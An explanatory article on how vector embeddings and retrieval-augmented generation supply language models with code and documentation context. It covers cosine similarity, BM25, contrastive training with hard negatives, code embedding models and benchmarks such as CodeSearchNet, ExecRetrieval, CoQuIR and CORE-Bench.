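# Vector embeddings and retrieved context in code and documentation search

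## How similarity search supplies a language model with context

A vector embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a piece of text or code. Engineers train the network to give nearby vectors to items with related meaning. A program can then search a collection by computing the embedding of a request, finding the closest stored embeddings and returning the text they belong to. Many coding assistants and documentation chatbots search this way and add the best matches to a language model's prompt, so the model can use them in its answer. This method is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

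A language model needs retrieved context because its model memory, which is what it retains from training, contains nothing from after its training data ends. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 as the end of that model's training data and 1 September 2026 as its release date, so the model was at least two months out of date at release. Anthropic plans to keep it available until September 2027 or later, by which time the gap will be more than a year. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026 for a rival model. If a programming library changes its interface after the cutoff, model memory still holds the old one, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns that answers about anything recent may be inaccurate.

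A language model's training data never included a company's private codebase, whatever the training cutoff date. A model answering questions about that code from memory can only guess from how such programs usually look.

Any information a language model lacks has to be supplied in its context, which is everything in the prompt when it answers. For a small project, it is sensible to paste in the whole codebase. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts a million tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. But Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for that model, so a full prompt costs $8 per question, before any discount for text that repeats between requests. Collections also outgrow the limit quickly. *Evaluating Semantic and Quality-Aware Retrieval for Source Code Repositories* (Horváth and Pietriková, 2026) describes a search system over C programs written by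 students and estimates costs for 3,000 pieces of code averaging 400 tokens, which total 1.2 million tokens and would not fit. The estimate for embedding all of them once was about two cents at the prices of the time. The system puts at most nine pieces into a prompt, which at that average length would cost about three cents of Fable 5.2 input.

### The pipeline

Horváth and Pietriková's system follows the standard sequence closely enough to serve as the example. Indexing happens once, before anyone asks a question. A program read 847 C files from seven beginners' assignments and cut them into 3,839 chunks, the units it embeds and later retrieves. Nearly every chunk was a single function. (The case of the code editor Cursor covers how to cut code well.) The program then sent each chunk, along with its file path, function name and programming language, to OpenAI's embedding model text-embedding-3-small,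 which returned 1,536 numbers per chunk. Including the path and name can help a chunk match relevant questions even when the code itself is terse.

The program stored every vector in a database, next to the chunk's text, path and line numbers. Such a database is called a vector index, and is organized so that a program can find the nearest vectors quickly, usually without checking all of them.

The program repeats the remaining steps for every question. It embeds the question, called the query, with the same model it used for the chunks. It ranks the chunks by how close their vectors are to the query's vector and takes the first k, where k is a small number the developer chooses. It copies the text of those chunks into the prompt with the question, and the language model generates an answer. Embedding the query and searching took less than a fifth of a second on average.

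The language model receives the text of the top k chunks, not their 1,536-number embeddings. It has no access to lower-ranked chunks, so if k is ten and the right function ranks eleventh, the model answers without that function's code.

### Cosine similarity

The usual score for comparing two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. For a query vector q and a chunk vector d it is

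cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

As a simplified example with three numbers per vector, suppose the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the collection holds two chunks, A with (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B with (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the denominator of the cosine similarity is 1.

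- Chunk A: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96
- Chunk B: 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.36

With k = 1, chunk A goes into the prompt and B stays out.

Dividing by the lengths matters when the vectors do not all have length 1. Tripling B to (0, 1.8, 2.4) raises its dot product with the query to 1.08, above A's, but its cosine similarity stays at 0.36 because its direction has not changed. Many systems scale every vector to length 1 in advance, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity.

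If chunk A is deleted, the program still has to return its best match, so B goes into the prompt with its score of 0.36, whether or not it is relevant. Horváth and Pietriková ran into this problem when they searched the student programs for linked lists, a common data structure that none of the seven assignments had required. Their system returned functions from a robot-navigation exercise and assorted helper code. A developer can set a minimum score, but the formula doesn't determine what it should be, since what counts as a high score depends on the embedding model. Horváth and Pietriková suggest that the interface tell users whether the match is weak, the subject is missing from the collection or the question is ambiguous. This is good advice but hard to follow, because all three can produce the same mediocre score.

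### Matching words instead

Semantic search ranks chunks by how similar their embeddings are to the query's embedding. Text search, the older alternative, matches words or patterns. Its simplest form is a command such as grep, which prints every line in a set of files that contains a given string, without ranking the results.

BM25 is a formula for ranking text matches that search engines have used for decades. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from a model of how often words appear in documents about a subject. A document gets points for each query word it contains, and its score is the total. Rare words add more points than common ones, so in a codebase "refund" counts for much more than "return". Each repeat of a word adds less than the one before, so a page can't reach the top just by repeating "refund" two hundred times. In the simplest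 version, with the formula's main constant set to 1, one occurrence gives half of the maximum that word can contribute, two give two thirds, and ten give about nine tenths.

BM25 also adjusts for document length. A long document's word counts should shrink in proportion to its length if the writer was wordy, but not if the document covers more material. BM25 compromises by shrinking the counts part of the way.

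Keyword search methods such as BM25 give a score of zero to a document that contains none of the query's words, however relevant it is. Semantic search can find such documents. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings. The passage that answers it calls Sauron a villain and never uses the phrase "bad guy". BM25 can match only the words of the film's title, which thousands of other passages may share, while a good embedding model places "bad guy" and "villain" close together.

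Karpukhin and colleagues searched 21 million Wikipedia passages and counted how often at least one of the first 20 results contained the answer to a question. On questions that people had typed into Google, their embedding search succeeded 78.4% of the time and BM25 59.1%. On SQuAD, a set of questions that annotators wrote while looking at the passage, BM25 did better, at 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that a large part of the reason is that the annotators reused the passage's words. Programmers also reuse exact wording when they search for a function name or paste in an error message, so code search includes many queries that share the text's wording and many that don't.

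### What the model receives

A new developer at a hypothetical web shop asks the coding assistant, "Where do we check a user's login?" The function that does this is called verifyCredentials, and it doesn't contain the words "login", "check" or "user", so BM25 gives it a score of zero. Running grep for "login" finds the code that draws the login form, which is related but does no checking.

An embedding model that has learned from many pairs of descriptions and functions (the subject of the next section) can place the question close to verifyCredentials all the same. With k = 2, the assistant might send the language model this:

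```
Answer the question using the code excerpts below. Cite the file
and line numbers you rely on. If the excerpts do not contain the
answer, say that you did not find it.
```

Excerpt 1: src/auth/credentials.js, lines 41-45
function verifyCredentials(email, password) {
  const account = accounts.findByEmail(email);
  if (!account) return false;
  return bcrypt.compareSync(password, account.passwordHash);
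}

Excerpt 2: src/pages/signIn.js, lines 8-10
function renderLoginForm(page) {
  page.show("login-form", { onSubmit: sendLogin });
}

Question: Where do we check a user's login?
```

A correct reply names verifyCredentials and points to lines 41 to 45 of the first file. The answer is grounded, meaning that the text in the context supports its claims, and the developer can confirm it in a few seconds by opening the file. The hard part was getting the function into the prompt. Once it is there, a current model can easily produce this answer.

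The instructions at the top of the prompt also guide the model's answer. Horváth and Pietriková label each excerpt with its file path, function name and line range. They instruct the model to cite an excerpt for every factual claim about a programmer, to report a missing feature as not found in the retrieved code, and not to invent file paths or functions. An optional second pass deletes sentences that lack a citation or misdescribe the code. These precautions are sensible, but nobody knows how well they work in this system because Horváth and Pietriková tested the search and did not score the written answers.

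### Scoring a search

Two measures recur in the cases that follow, and both require a list of the chunks relevant to each query. Usually, people compile this list by hand or a program derives it from a record of what programmers did.

Recall@k is the share of relevant items that appear among the first k results. If four functions are relevant to a question and three of them are in the first ten results, Recall@10 is 75%. Karpukhin and colleagues used top-k accuracy, a more lenient measure that counts a question as a success if at least one suitable passage appears in the first k results. Finding one of the four functions would give 25% recall but count as a success under top-k accuracy. One passage is generally enough to answer a factual question but not to make a change that touches four files, so recall is more useful for code.

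Recall ignores order within the first k. NDCG@10, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, takes order into account. Each relevant result in the first ten earns its relevance grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank i:

DCG@10 = sum over ranks i = 1 to 10 of (grade at rank i) / log₂(i + 1)

The score is this total divided by the total for the best possible ordering, multiplied by 100, so it ranges from 0 to 100. With a single relevant chunk in the collection, the search scores 100 if it ranks that chunk first, 63 if second, 50 if third, 29 if tenth and 0 if below tenth. With two relevant chunks, ranked first and third, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and the best possible total is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 92.

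The student-code system scored 82 on this scale for plain semantic search, measured over the first five results instead of ten. That score is an average over only 15 queries, including a zero for the linked-list query. Horváth and Pietriková themselves graded the results that their own search modes had returned, so the calculation left out any relevant student whom every mode missed. Most search benchmarks have some version of this problem, and NDCG figures from different collections are hardly comparable.

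### Where the method came from

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the technique its name. It joined a text generator to dense passage retrieval, a search method that the same Facebook laboratory had produced a month earlier. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words and embedded each one. For every question, their system retrieved a handful of chunks, generated an answer from the question and each chunk separately, and weighted the results by how well each chunk had matched. Most current systems put all the retrieved chunks into one prompt instead, but the search still supplies the text and the model still writes the answer. Lewis and colleagues described this as combining two memories, one in the model's weights and one in a text index that people can read and edit.

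The generator, BART, had 400 million parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. With retrieval, it gave exactly the right answer to 44.5% of the Google questions. T5, a model with 11 billion parameters, nearly thirty times as many, got 34.5% without retrieval.

When Lewis and colleagues replaced the learned search with BM25, the score on a development set of the same questions fell from 44.0% to 31.8%. BM25 did slightly better than the learned search on FEVER, a task of judging whether Wikipedia supports a claim, perhaps because the claims contain many names.

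Karpukhin and colleagues measured retrieval and answering separately on the same Google questions. The first 100 results included a passage containing the answer for 85.4% of the questions. The network that read the passages and picked out an answer, which worked best with 50 passages, was exactly right for 41.5%. Part of the gap comes from strict marking, which counts a correct answer as wrong if it is worded differently, and these reading networks have improved greatly since 2020. Still, for a large share of the questions, the system found the needed text but failed to answer correctly.

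A wrong answer from a RAG system can come from a search that missed the right text or a model that misused it. Better embeddings, or plain grep, may fix a search that missed the function, but they won't help a model that had the right documentation in its prompt and still wrote the old function call. The cases below separate these failures where the evidence allows, which is less often than would be useful.

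Even when it works perfectly, similarity search ranks text only by similarity, which doesn't measure whether the text is true or current. The embedding model computes a vector from the words it receives, so the code comment "passwords expire after 90 days" gets the same vector whether or not it is true. Two versions of a documentation page that differ in one number get nearly identical vectors, so which one ranks higher is almost arbitrary.

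Developers can add other signals to the ranking, but these can push relevant results down. Horváth and Pietriková had a language model grade each function for readability, error handling and other qualities, then re-sorted the search results by grade. For queries about what the code does, such as finding functions that read files, the ranking score dropped from 76 to 32 because tidy but irrelevant functions moved up.

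An experiment by Lewis and colleagues shows how an outdated index leads to outdated answers. They picked 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018 and asked their system who held each one, first with an index built from the 2016 Wikipedia and then with one from 2018. Each index gave about 70% correct answers for its own year, which showed, as they intended, that changing the index could update the system without retraining. But only 4% of the answers from the 2016 index were correct for 2018. For most of the 82 offices, the search found passages on the right office and the generator interpreted them correctly, but the answer named someone who had since left.

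## CodeSearchNet and its successors: training a model to match text with code

An embedding model learns to match text with code from descriptions paired with the code they describe. Programmers produce such pairs whenever they comment their functions. In *CodeSearchNet Challenge*, Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) collected about two million of these pairs, and developers of code embedding models still train and test on them.

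### Comments as training data

Husain and colleagues at GitHub and Microsoft wanted enough data to train large networks, but paying experts to label millions of examples was not feasible. Instead, they split public GitHub projects in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby into functions and kept whatever documentation the programmers had written. This gave them about 6.5 million functions, 2.3 million of them with documentation.

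Comments are useful for training because they describe in English what a function does, often in different words from the code. Husain and colleagues give the example of a method named deserialize_JSON_obj_from_stream, which may be the right result for "read JSON data" although the two share only the word JSON. A model trained on thousands of comments about reading data, each paired with a function that deserializes something, can learn the connection. It can then match queries to the four million functions that have no comment.

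Husain and colleagues cleaned the raw pairs by cutting each comment to its first paragraph, which is closer to the length of a search query. They also dropped comments shorter than three tokens, functions shorter than three lines, test functions, constructors and near-duplicates.

They acknowledged that the result was still noisy. The person who writes a comment has usually just written the code and reuses its vocabulary, which someone searching for the function doesn't know. Some comments described an older version of the code. Later, in *CoRNStack*, Suresh, Reddy and colleagues (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter language model judge random samples of the pairs, and it rated only 55.8% of the functions as fully answering their comments. The model was small, so the exact figure is not very reliable.

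Husain and colleagues tested their models in two ways, which let them measure how much the difference between comments and queries matters. In the first test, the model got a comment and had to find its function among 999 others. The score was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranks it second scores 0.5. The best model used self-attention, the mechanism behind today's language models, and scored 0.70. The second test used 99 real queries from the Bing search engine, with results that programmers had graded by hand. On NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, the self-attention model scored 24. A much simpler model, which learns a vector for each word fragment and ignores word order, scored 34, and the keyword search engine Elasticsearch scored 20.5. The self-attention model's advantage at matching comments didn't carry over to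 what people type into a search box.

The programmers who graded the results also noticed that a search for "convert int to string" would return a function called stringToInt, which matches the words but does the opposite. Newer models are far better at finding code on the right subject, but they still have trouble with such distinctions.

### Two encoders

An encoder is the network that computes an embedding. Husain and colleagues used one encoder for English and one for each programming language, and trained them together so that their 128-number outputs could be compared directly. More recent models use a single network for both the query and the code but still process them separately, and people still call this a two-encoder (or bi-encoder) design.

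Encoding code and queries separately lets a program index a whole codebase before anyone asks a question, because a function's vector doesn't depend on the query.

The alternative is a network that reads the query and the function together and scores the pair, as in *CodeBERT* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020). This model can relate each word of the query to each part of the code, and it raised mean reciprocal rank on the comment-matching test to 0.76, from 0.56 for the best of the 2019 models. (Both figures are averages over the six languages, which is why the 0.56 is lower than the 0.70 above.) But the scores can't be computed before the query arrives, so searching a million functions takes a million runs of the network per query.

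Many systems now combine two kinds of model. A two-encoder model picks perhaps 100 candidates, and a slower model, called a reranker, processes them together with the query and reorders them. The reranker can't recover a function that the first model left out. Suresh and colleagues trained both kinds. On CodeSearchNet, their reranker raised mean reciprocal rank from 0.78 to 0.81, and on AdvTest, a harder Python benchmark, from 0.57 to 0.69.

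### The contrastive loss

Training needs a number that says how badly the model is doing, called a loss, so that a program can adjust the network to lower it. Code embedding models use a contrastive loss, which compares the correct pair with wrong ones. For one query it is

loss = −log( exp(s⁺/t) / Σ exp(s/t) )

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the query and its correct function. The sum in the denominator runs over all the candidates, including the correct one, and the logarithm is natural. The temperature t is a small constant that the developer picks. The fraction is between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that the model assigns to the correct function. The loss is near zero when this probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls.

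Suppose the correct function has similarity 0.8, two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.2, and t = 0.1. Dividing by t gives 8, 6 and 2.

- Correct function: exp(8) ≈ 2,981
- Wrong function at 0.6: exp(6) ≈ 403
- Wrong function at 0.2: exp(2) ≈ 7

The total is about 3,392, so the correct function gets probability 2,981 / 3,392 ≈ 0.88, and the loss is −log(0.88) ≈ 0.13.

Almost all of that loss comes from the function at 0.6. The loss would be 0.002 without it, but still 0.127 without the function at 0.2. Training also pushes the 0.6 function away from the query about 55 times as hard as the 0.2 function, because the derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong function's similarity is that function's probability divided by t.

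The temperature controls this concentration. With t = 1, the three probabilities would be 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23, and training would push down the score of the obviously wrong function two thirds as strongly as that of the plausible one. Suresh and colleagues set t to 0.07. Husain and colleagues used no temperature, but they compared vectors by raw dot product, which has no upper limit, so the network could sharpen the differences by making its vectors longer.

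Most of the wrong functions come from the training pairs themselves, so they require no extra data. The model trains on a batch of pairs at a time, and each query's correct function serves as a wrong answer for all the other queries in the batch. In a batch of 512 pairs, each query has 511 wrong functions.

### Hard negatives

Wrong answers taken from a random batch are nearly all easy to rule out. If the query is about parsing dates, the other functions might resize images or open network connections. Their similarity to the query is 0.2 or below, so the model learns almost nothing from them. Developers therefore add hard negatives, which are wrong functions that look right, such as one that formats a date instead of parsing it.

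Suresh and colleagues used an existing embedding model to find negative examples, which were functions that scored high for a comment but belonged to a different one. Some of these functions are also correct answers, since GitHub holds thousands of functions that parse dates. Training the model to push them away would teach it to reject good matches, so the researchers discarded any function whose similarity to the comment was above 95% of the true function's similarity. A program drew 15 of the remaining functions per query, favouring harder ones as training went on.

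They also filtered the correct pairs, keeping a pair only if the function ranked first or second for its comment in the whole collection and had a similarity above 0.7. This left 21 million of more than 200 million pairs. The filter removes many comments that don't describe their code, but it probably also removes some good pairs whose wording the older embedding model couldn't connect, the pairs a new model could learn most from.

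Suresh and colleagues trained on a tenth of the data to measure what each step contributed. A model trained on unfiltered pairs with only random wrong answers scored 56.7 on CodeSearchNet (mean reciprocal rank times 100). Filtering the pairs raised this to 63.3, and adding hard negatives raised it to 71.4. Choosing more varied hard negatives and ordering them by difficulty added another 1.3 points. On AdvTest, filtering added less than two points and hard negatives added more than nine.

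### From CodeBERT to Qwen3-Embedding

Feng and colleagues trained CodeBERT on the same data as the 2019 models, but gave it two other tasks before training it for search. They took the architecture of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter text model, and trained it on CodeSearchNet's functions and comments to guess the 15% of tokens they had hidden and to spot tokens that a program had swapped. The survey *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (2025) groups CodeBERT with CuBERT, a similar model from about the same time, and lists successors such as UniXcoder that trained with a contrastive loss on pairs of code. One way to make such pairs is to rename a function's variables or insert lines that do nothing, then treat the two versions as a match.

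Suresh and colleagues made CodeRankEmbed by training a text search model on their filtered pairs. It has 137 million parameters, hardly more than CodeBERT. It scored 77.9 on CodeSearchNet, against 71.2 for CodeSage-Large, a code model nearly ten times its size, so at that point better data helped more than a larger network.

The next change was to start from a language model, which has already learned a great deal about code before anyone trains it to search. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, converted language models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, into embedding models. Kryvosheieva, Sturua and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Code Embeddings from Code Generation Models*, did the same at the company Jina AI with two small models, of about 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, that Alibaba had built to write code. These models read strictly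 from left to right, so only the state at the last token reflects the whole text, and both teams use that state as the embedding. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that averaging the states of all the tokens worked less well.

With so much already learned, the search training can be short. The smaller Jina model took about eight hours on four graphics processors. Its pairs came from comments, commit messages, programming problems and forum answers, and GPT-4o wrote examples where real ones were scarce. Zhang and colleagues relied much more on generated data. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters read documents and wrote questions that a particular kind of reader might ask about them, which produced some 150 million pairs. They then trained further on 12 million of the best generated pairs and 7 million labelled ones, and CodeSearchNet was still among the labelled sets. For code, the 150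 million pairs made little difference. Leaving them out lowered the smallest model's average on 12 code search tasks from 75.4 to 74.6, while its multilingual average fell by three points. (The code editor Cursor trains on records of coding-agent sessions instead.)

Both families also accept instructions. The Jina models put a fixed sentence before the text, which depends on which of five tasks the model is doing. For a search from English to code, the query begins "Find the most relevant code snippet given the following query", and each function begins "Candidate code snippet". Users of the Qwen3 models write their own instruction, which goes before the query only, so changing it doesn't require rebuilding the index.

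Vectors have grown longer since 2019, when they had 128 numbers. CodeBERT's have 768, according to *How to get better embeddings with code pre-trained models?* (2023). Jina AI's *jina code embeddings 0.5b* lists 896 for the smaller Jina model, and *jina code embeddings 1.5b* lists 1,536 for the larger. The Qwen3 models have 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096. At four bytes per number, a million chunks take half a gigabyte with the 2019 vectors and about 16 with the longest Qwen3 ones. The developers of the Jina and Qwen3 models therefore train them so that the first part of each vector works as a shorter embedding. For the smaller Jina model, Jina AI suggests using 128 or 256 numbers for a fast first search and all 896 to reorder the top candidates. Longer vectors can separate more chunks, up to limits that the LIMIT benchmark measures.

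The largest Qwen3 model scores 92.7 (NDCG@10) on CodeSearchNet and 38.0 on CoSQA, a benchmark of queries people typed into a web search engine. Errors in CoSQA's labels explain some of the difference, and the model was trained on CodeSearchNet's training pairs. But the gap that Husain and colleagues found in 2019 between comments and queries remains. Developers have since trained models on more realistic queries, such as GitHub issues for SweRankEmbed-Large, which *CORE-Bench* (2026) includes among its repository search models.

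### Function and style

Two programs can be similar because they do the same thing or because the same person wrote them. Comparing their embeddings gives a single similarity score, which has to favour one kind of resemblance to some extent. *Lost in the Latent Space* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured which kind 14 models favour.

The main experiment had two retrieval tasks, both using a solution to a programming contest problem as the query. In the first, the model had to find solutions to the same problem in the two other languages (out of C++, Java and Python). In the second, it had to find other programs by the same author. Both scores are the share of queries with at least one correct result in the top ten.

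| Model | Same problem, other language | Same author |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 99.1% | 32.3% |
| voyage-code-3 (Voyage AI) | 98.5% | 47.1% |
| Jina's 1.5-billion-parameter code model | 98.5% | 33.8% |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 50.0% | 94.8% |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 14.2% | 97.3% |
| UniXcoder | 12.6% | 88.8% |

Across all 14 models, the scores for finding code that solves the same problem and code by the same author have a correlation of −0.93. The experiment had 50 authors per language, so ten random results would include the right author about 18% of the time. Qwen3-Embedding-8B is not far above that. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were better at finding the same problem and worse at finding the same author.

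Whether a model is labelled as a code model or a general-purpose one is a poor guide to its side of the table. UniXcoder is a code model and is at the bottom for function, while the Qwen3 models are general-purpose. Training data probably matters more. The Jina models' training data includes Codeforces submissions and sets of solutions to the same problem in different languages, according to Kryvosheieva and colleagues. Sun and colleagues also drew the first task from Codeforces, so Jina's 98.5% partly reflects familiar material. They say they can't rule out this kind of exposure.

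They also trained small classifiers on the frozen embeddings to see what information remained. One predicted which algorithms a program used, and the other its author. Here the trade-off was weaker, with a correlation of −0.47, which could plausibly be chance with only 14 models. Even the models that were bad at author retrieval kept considerable information about authorship. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the author classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.55 (F1, where 1 is perfect) with 50 authors to choose from. So the vectors still contain information about style, but it has little influence on which vectors are close together.

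For the last experiment, GPT-5.4 rewrote 300 short programs in ways that kept their behaviour, such as turning a for-loop into a while-loop, splitting a function into helpers or adding dead code (code that never runs). Sun and colleagues kept only the 4,500 rewrites that passed 100 tests and measured how far each one moved the embedding. Dead code and new helper functions moved it most, and changes to loops and branches moved it least. In UniXcoder, adding a lot of dead code lowered the cosine similarity between the old and new versions to about 0.55.

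Sun and colleagues conclude that models that are good at finding the same function are less sensitive to rewrites. This holds on average, but the cosine scores of E5-Base, a general-purpose model from 2022, changed less than those of the code model CodeR under every kind of heavy rewrite. E5-Base found the same problem for only 15% of queries, compared with 99.6% for CodeR. Cosine scores from different models are on different scales, so I would trust the comparison between kinds of rewrite more than the comparison between models.

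The models at the top of the table look like the right ones for documentation and code search, since a developer who asks where the login check happens doesn't care who wrote it. But the test compares code with code, and developers ask questions in English. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which Horváth and Pietriková used for the student programs, found a program solving the same problem in another programming language for only 17.6% of queries, yet it worked reasonably well for their English questions.

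### Correct code and nearly correct code

*ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) tests whether embeddings distinguish a correct function from a nearly identical one with a small bug. Kapoor and Khan had GPT-5.4 write 939 Python functions with tests, and up to four broken versions of each function, with one edit per version, such as a wrong comparison or a missing check for an edge case. They ran all the code to confirm that the correct functions passed and the broken ones failed. Then they put all 4,694 pieces of code into one collection and searched it with an English description of each function.

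The best model, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, ranked the correct function first for 99.3% of the queries when the collection had no broken versions, 67.8% when it had one per function, and 33.1% when it had all four. Picking at random among the five versions would give 20%. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 21.4%, so it was finding the right family of functions but choosing among the versions almost at random. When asked for a function that finds the lowest set bit of a number, Gemini Embedding 2 ranked three broken versions above the working one.

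This is unsurprising given how these models learn. Pairs of comments and functions hardly ever include both a working function and the same function with a bug, so the loss doesn't push the two apart. The usual filtering of hard negatives may even prevent the model from learning the difference. A version with one changed character has almost the same similarity to the comment as the original, so a rule like the 95% cut-off would discard it as a probable duplicate.

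Gemini Embedding 2 placed the correct function in the first ten results for all 939 queries. With k = 10, the language model therefore receives the working version along with its broken near-copies and has to tell them apart by reading or running them. With k = 1, it receives a buggy version two times in three. It matters how often real collections hold such near-copies. Kapoor and Khan didn't measure this, but they name some likely places: utility functions that teams copied and then changed separately, failed attempts saved by an agent, and indexes of old commits.

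Geng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoQuIR*, asked a broader question with flaws from real projects. They matched 42,725 queries with good and bad versions of code in 11 programming languages and tested 23 search methods. Their main measure is pairwise preference accuracy, the share of good–bad pairs in which the good version scores higher. A coin toss gives 50%. These are results for four of their seven datasets:

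| Good version and bad version | voyage-code-3 | text-embedding-3-large | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and buggy Java code | 68.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% |
| Code before and after a security patch | 69.6% | 64.5% | 56.8% |
| Secure and vulnerable code from GitHub commits | 57.5% | 47.6% | 51.1% |
| Current and deprecated library calls | 57.3% | 53.4% | 17.7% |

voyage-code-3 was the best overall, and it is good at finding code on the right subject, with NDCG@10 between 75 and 86 on these four sets. It still scored the deprecated version at least as high as the current one in more than four pairs out of ten.

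The first two rows probably overstate how well all three methods perform. A language model wrote those queries by summarizing the fixed code, so their wording is closer to the fix, and even BM25, which cannot recognize bugs, gets 65% on the Java set. For the deprecated calls, the summaries left out the names of the library functions, and the advantage mostly disappears. BM25's low score of 17.7% may be partly an artefact, because a tie counts as a failure and BM25 can easily give the same score to two versions that share the same query words.

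The published results also appear to contain a copying error. CodeRankEmbed and an unrelated model, Instructor-base, have identical preference scores on six of the seven datasets, and so do two other models. The table above omits CodeRankEmbed for this reason.

Geng and colleagues tested the models that accept instructions with an instruction asking for high-quality code, with one asking for low-quality code, and with no instruction, and the scores hardly changed.

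Training on the distinction worked better. Geng and colleagues trained two existing search models on pairs of good and flawed code, with the flawed version as the hard negative. Preference accuracy rose by 20 to 30%, and the models stayed about as good at finding relevant code. When three code-writing models received examples from the retrained search, they wrote fewer vulnerabilities and called fewer deprecated functions. These code-writing models were already old and had between 1 and 6 billion parameters, and a current model might have ignored the bad examples anyway.

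The gain on deprecated calls is also less general than it looks, because the training examples came from the same list of 145 replaced library functions as the test. The models may have learned the list, which won't include functions deprecated later. Embedding models, like language models, have a training cutoff, and replacing one with a newer model means embedding the whole collection again.

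## CORE-Bench and Agent Retrieval Bench: searching a repository for a real task

CodeSearchNet and most of its successors test whether a model can find the function that fits a description. A programmer fixing a bug has a description of the symptom, and the code they need may look nothing like it. If a web page shows yesterday's date, the cause may be a time-zone setting in a configuration file. The programmer will also want to see the tests for the date code and the other functions that call it.

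A coding agent, a language model that searches, reads, edits and runs code in a loop, has the same need. Qin and Xie (2026), in *Agent Retrieval Bench*, call a file "agentically relevant" if reading it would help the agent take its next correct step, whether or not the file resembles the query. In their example from Tokio, a Rust library, a reviewer looking at a test file wrote, "Please also test the drop(tx) case." The programmer's next commit changed chan.rs, an implementation file in another directory. A similarity search would probably rank the test file near the top, but the agent already has that file.

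### CORE-Bench: labels from past changes

*CORE-Bench* (June 2026) has three levels, and comparing a model's scores across them shows how well its ability at ordinary code search carries over to finding code for a real task. Level 1 is ordinary code search, with about 173,000 queries from existing test sets such as CodeSearchNet and CoSQA. In level 2, the query is a bug report or feature request, and the model has to find the chunks that programmers edited in response. Level 3 adds the supporting code, tests and documentation that help someone make the change.

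The level 2 labels come from the SWE-bench family of benchmarks, which pair real GitHub requests with the patches that resolved them. CORE-Bench first dropped 489 requests, most of which gave away the answer. For example, one for the web framework Django named the file and the exact lines to update. For the remaining requests, CORE-Bench restored each repository (a project's files and their history) to its state just before the patch, split the files into chunks, and marked every chunk whose lines the patch changed as relevant. This gave 5,061 queries over 632 repositories, with about ten relevant chunks per query.

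The snapshot has to predate the patch, because a current copy of the repository already contains the fix. Code written in response to a request often shares the request's wording, so a search of the current copy could find the solution.

These labels record what one programmer did, so chunks that a different but equally good fix would have edited count as wrong answers.

Level 3 was harder to label because nobody records what a programmer reads before making a change. The team had an agent attempt the tasks, collected the code it opened, and had language models vote on which pieces were relevant. This expanded the target from 1 chunk to 58 for one Django request, and from 2 chunks to 121 for a request about the networking library grpc-go.

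To check the labels, the team ran the agent again and let it read only the labelled code. On SWE-bench Verified, it solved 62% of the tasks with the level 2 chunks and 69% with the level 3 chunks, compared with 73% when it could read everything. On Multi-SWE-bench, which covers languages other than Python, it solved 23.3% with level 2, 39.5% with level 3 and 42.0% when it could read everything. So the surrounding code helps, although these figures probably overstate the quality of the labels, which came from what an agent had opened on earlier attempts at the same tasks.

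The scores below are NDCG@10.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 34.7 | 13.0 | 20.5 |
| CodeRankEmbed | 47.4 | 12.1 | 22.5 |
| SweRankEmbed-Large | 45.4 | 22.4 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 71.7 | 20.3 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, fine-tuned | 58.1 | 26.5 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B, fine-tuned | 63.0 | 32.8 | 50.2 |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B falls from 71.7 on level 1 to 20.3 on level 2. CodeRankEmbed beats BM25 comfortably on level 1 but scores slightly below it on level 2. Level 3 looks easier than level 2 only because each query has four times as many relevant chunks, so some are more likely to appear in the first ten. On Recall@100, Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores 96.9 on level 1, 48.0 on level 2 and 41.5 on level 3. A tool that put the first hundred chunks into the prompt would leave out about half of the code that has to change.

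The queries may also be more helpful to a search than the ones real assistants receive. When a language model rewrote the requests as the short, casual questions that developers type to an assistant, the level 2 score of Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell further, to 17.2. Long bug reports contain error messages, class names and web addresses that a search can match, and a summary tends to lose some of them. Anyone using an assistant to search code is probably better off pasting in the whole error.

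### Training on pull requests

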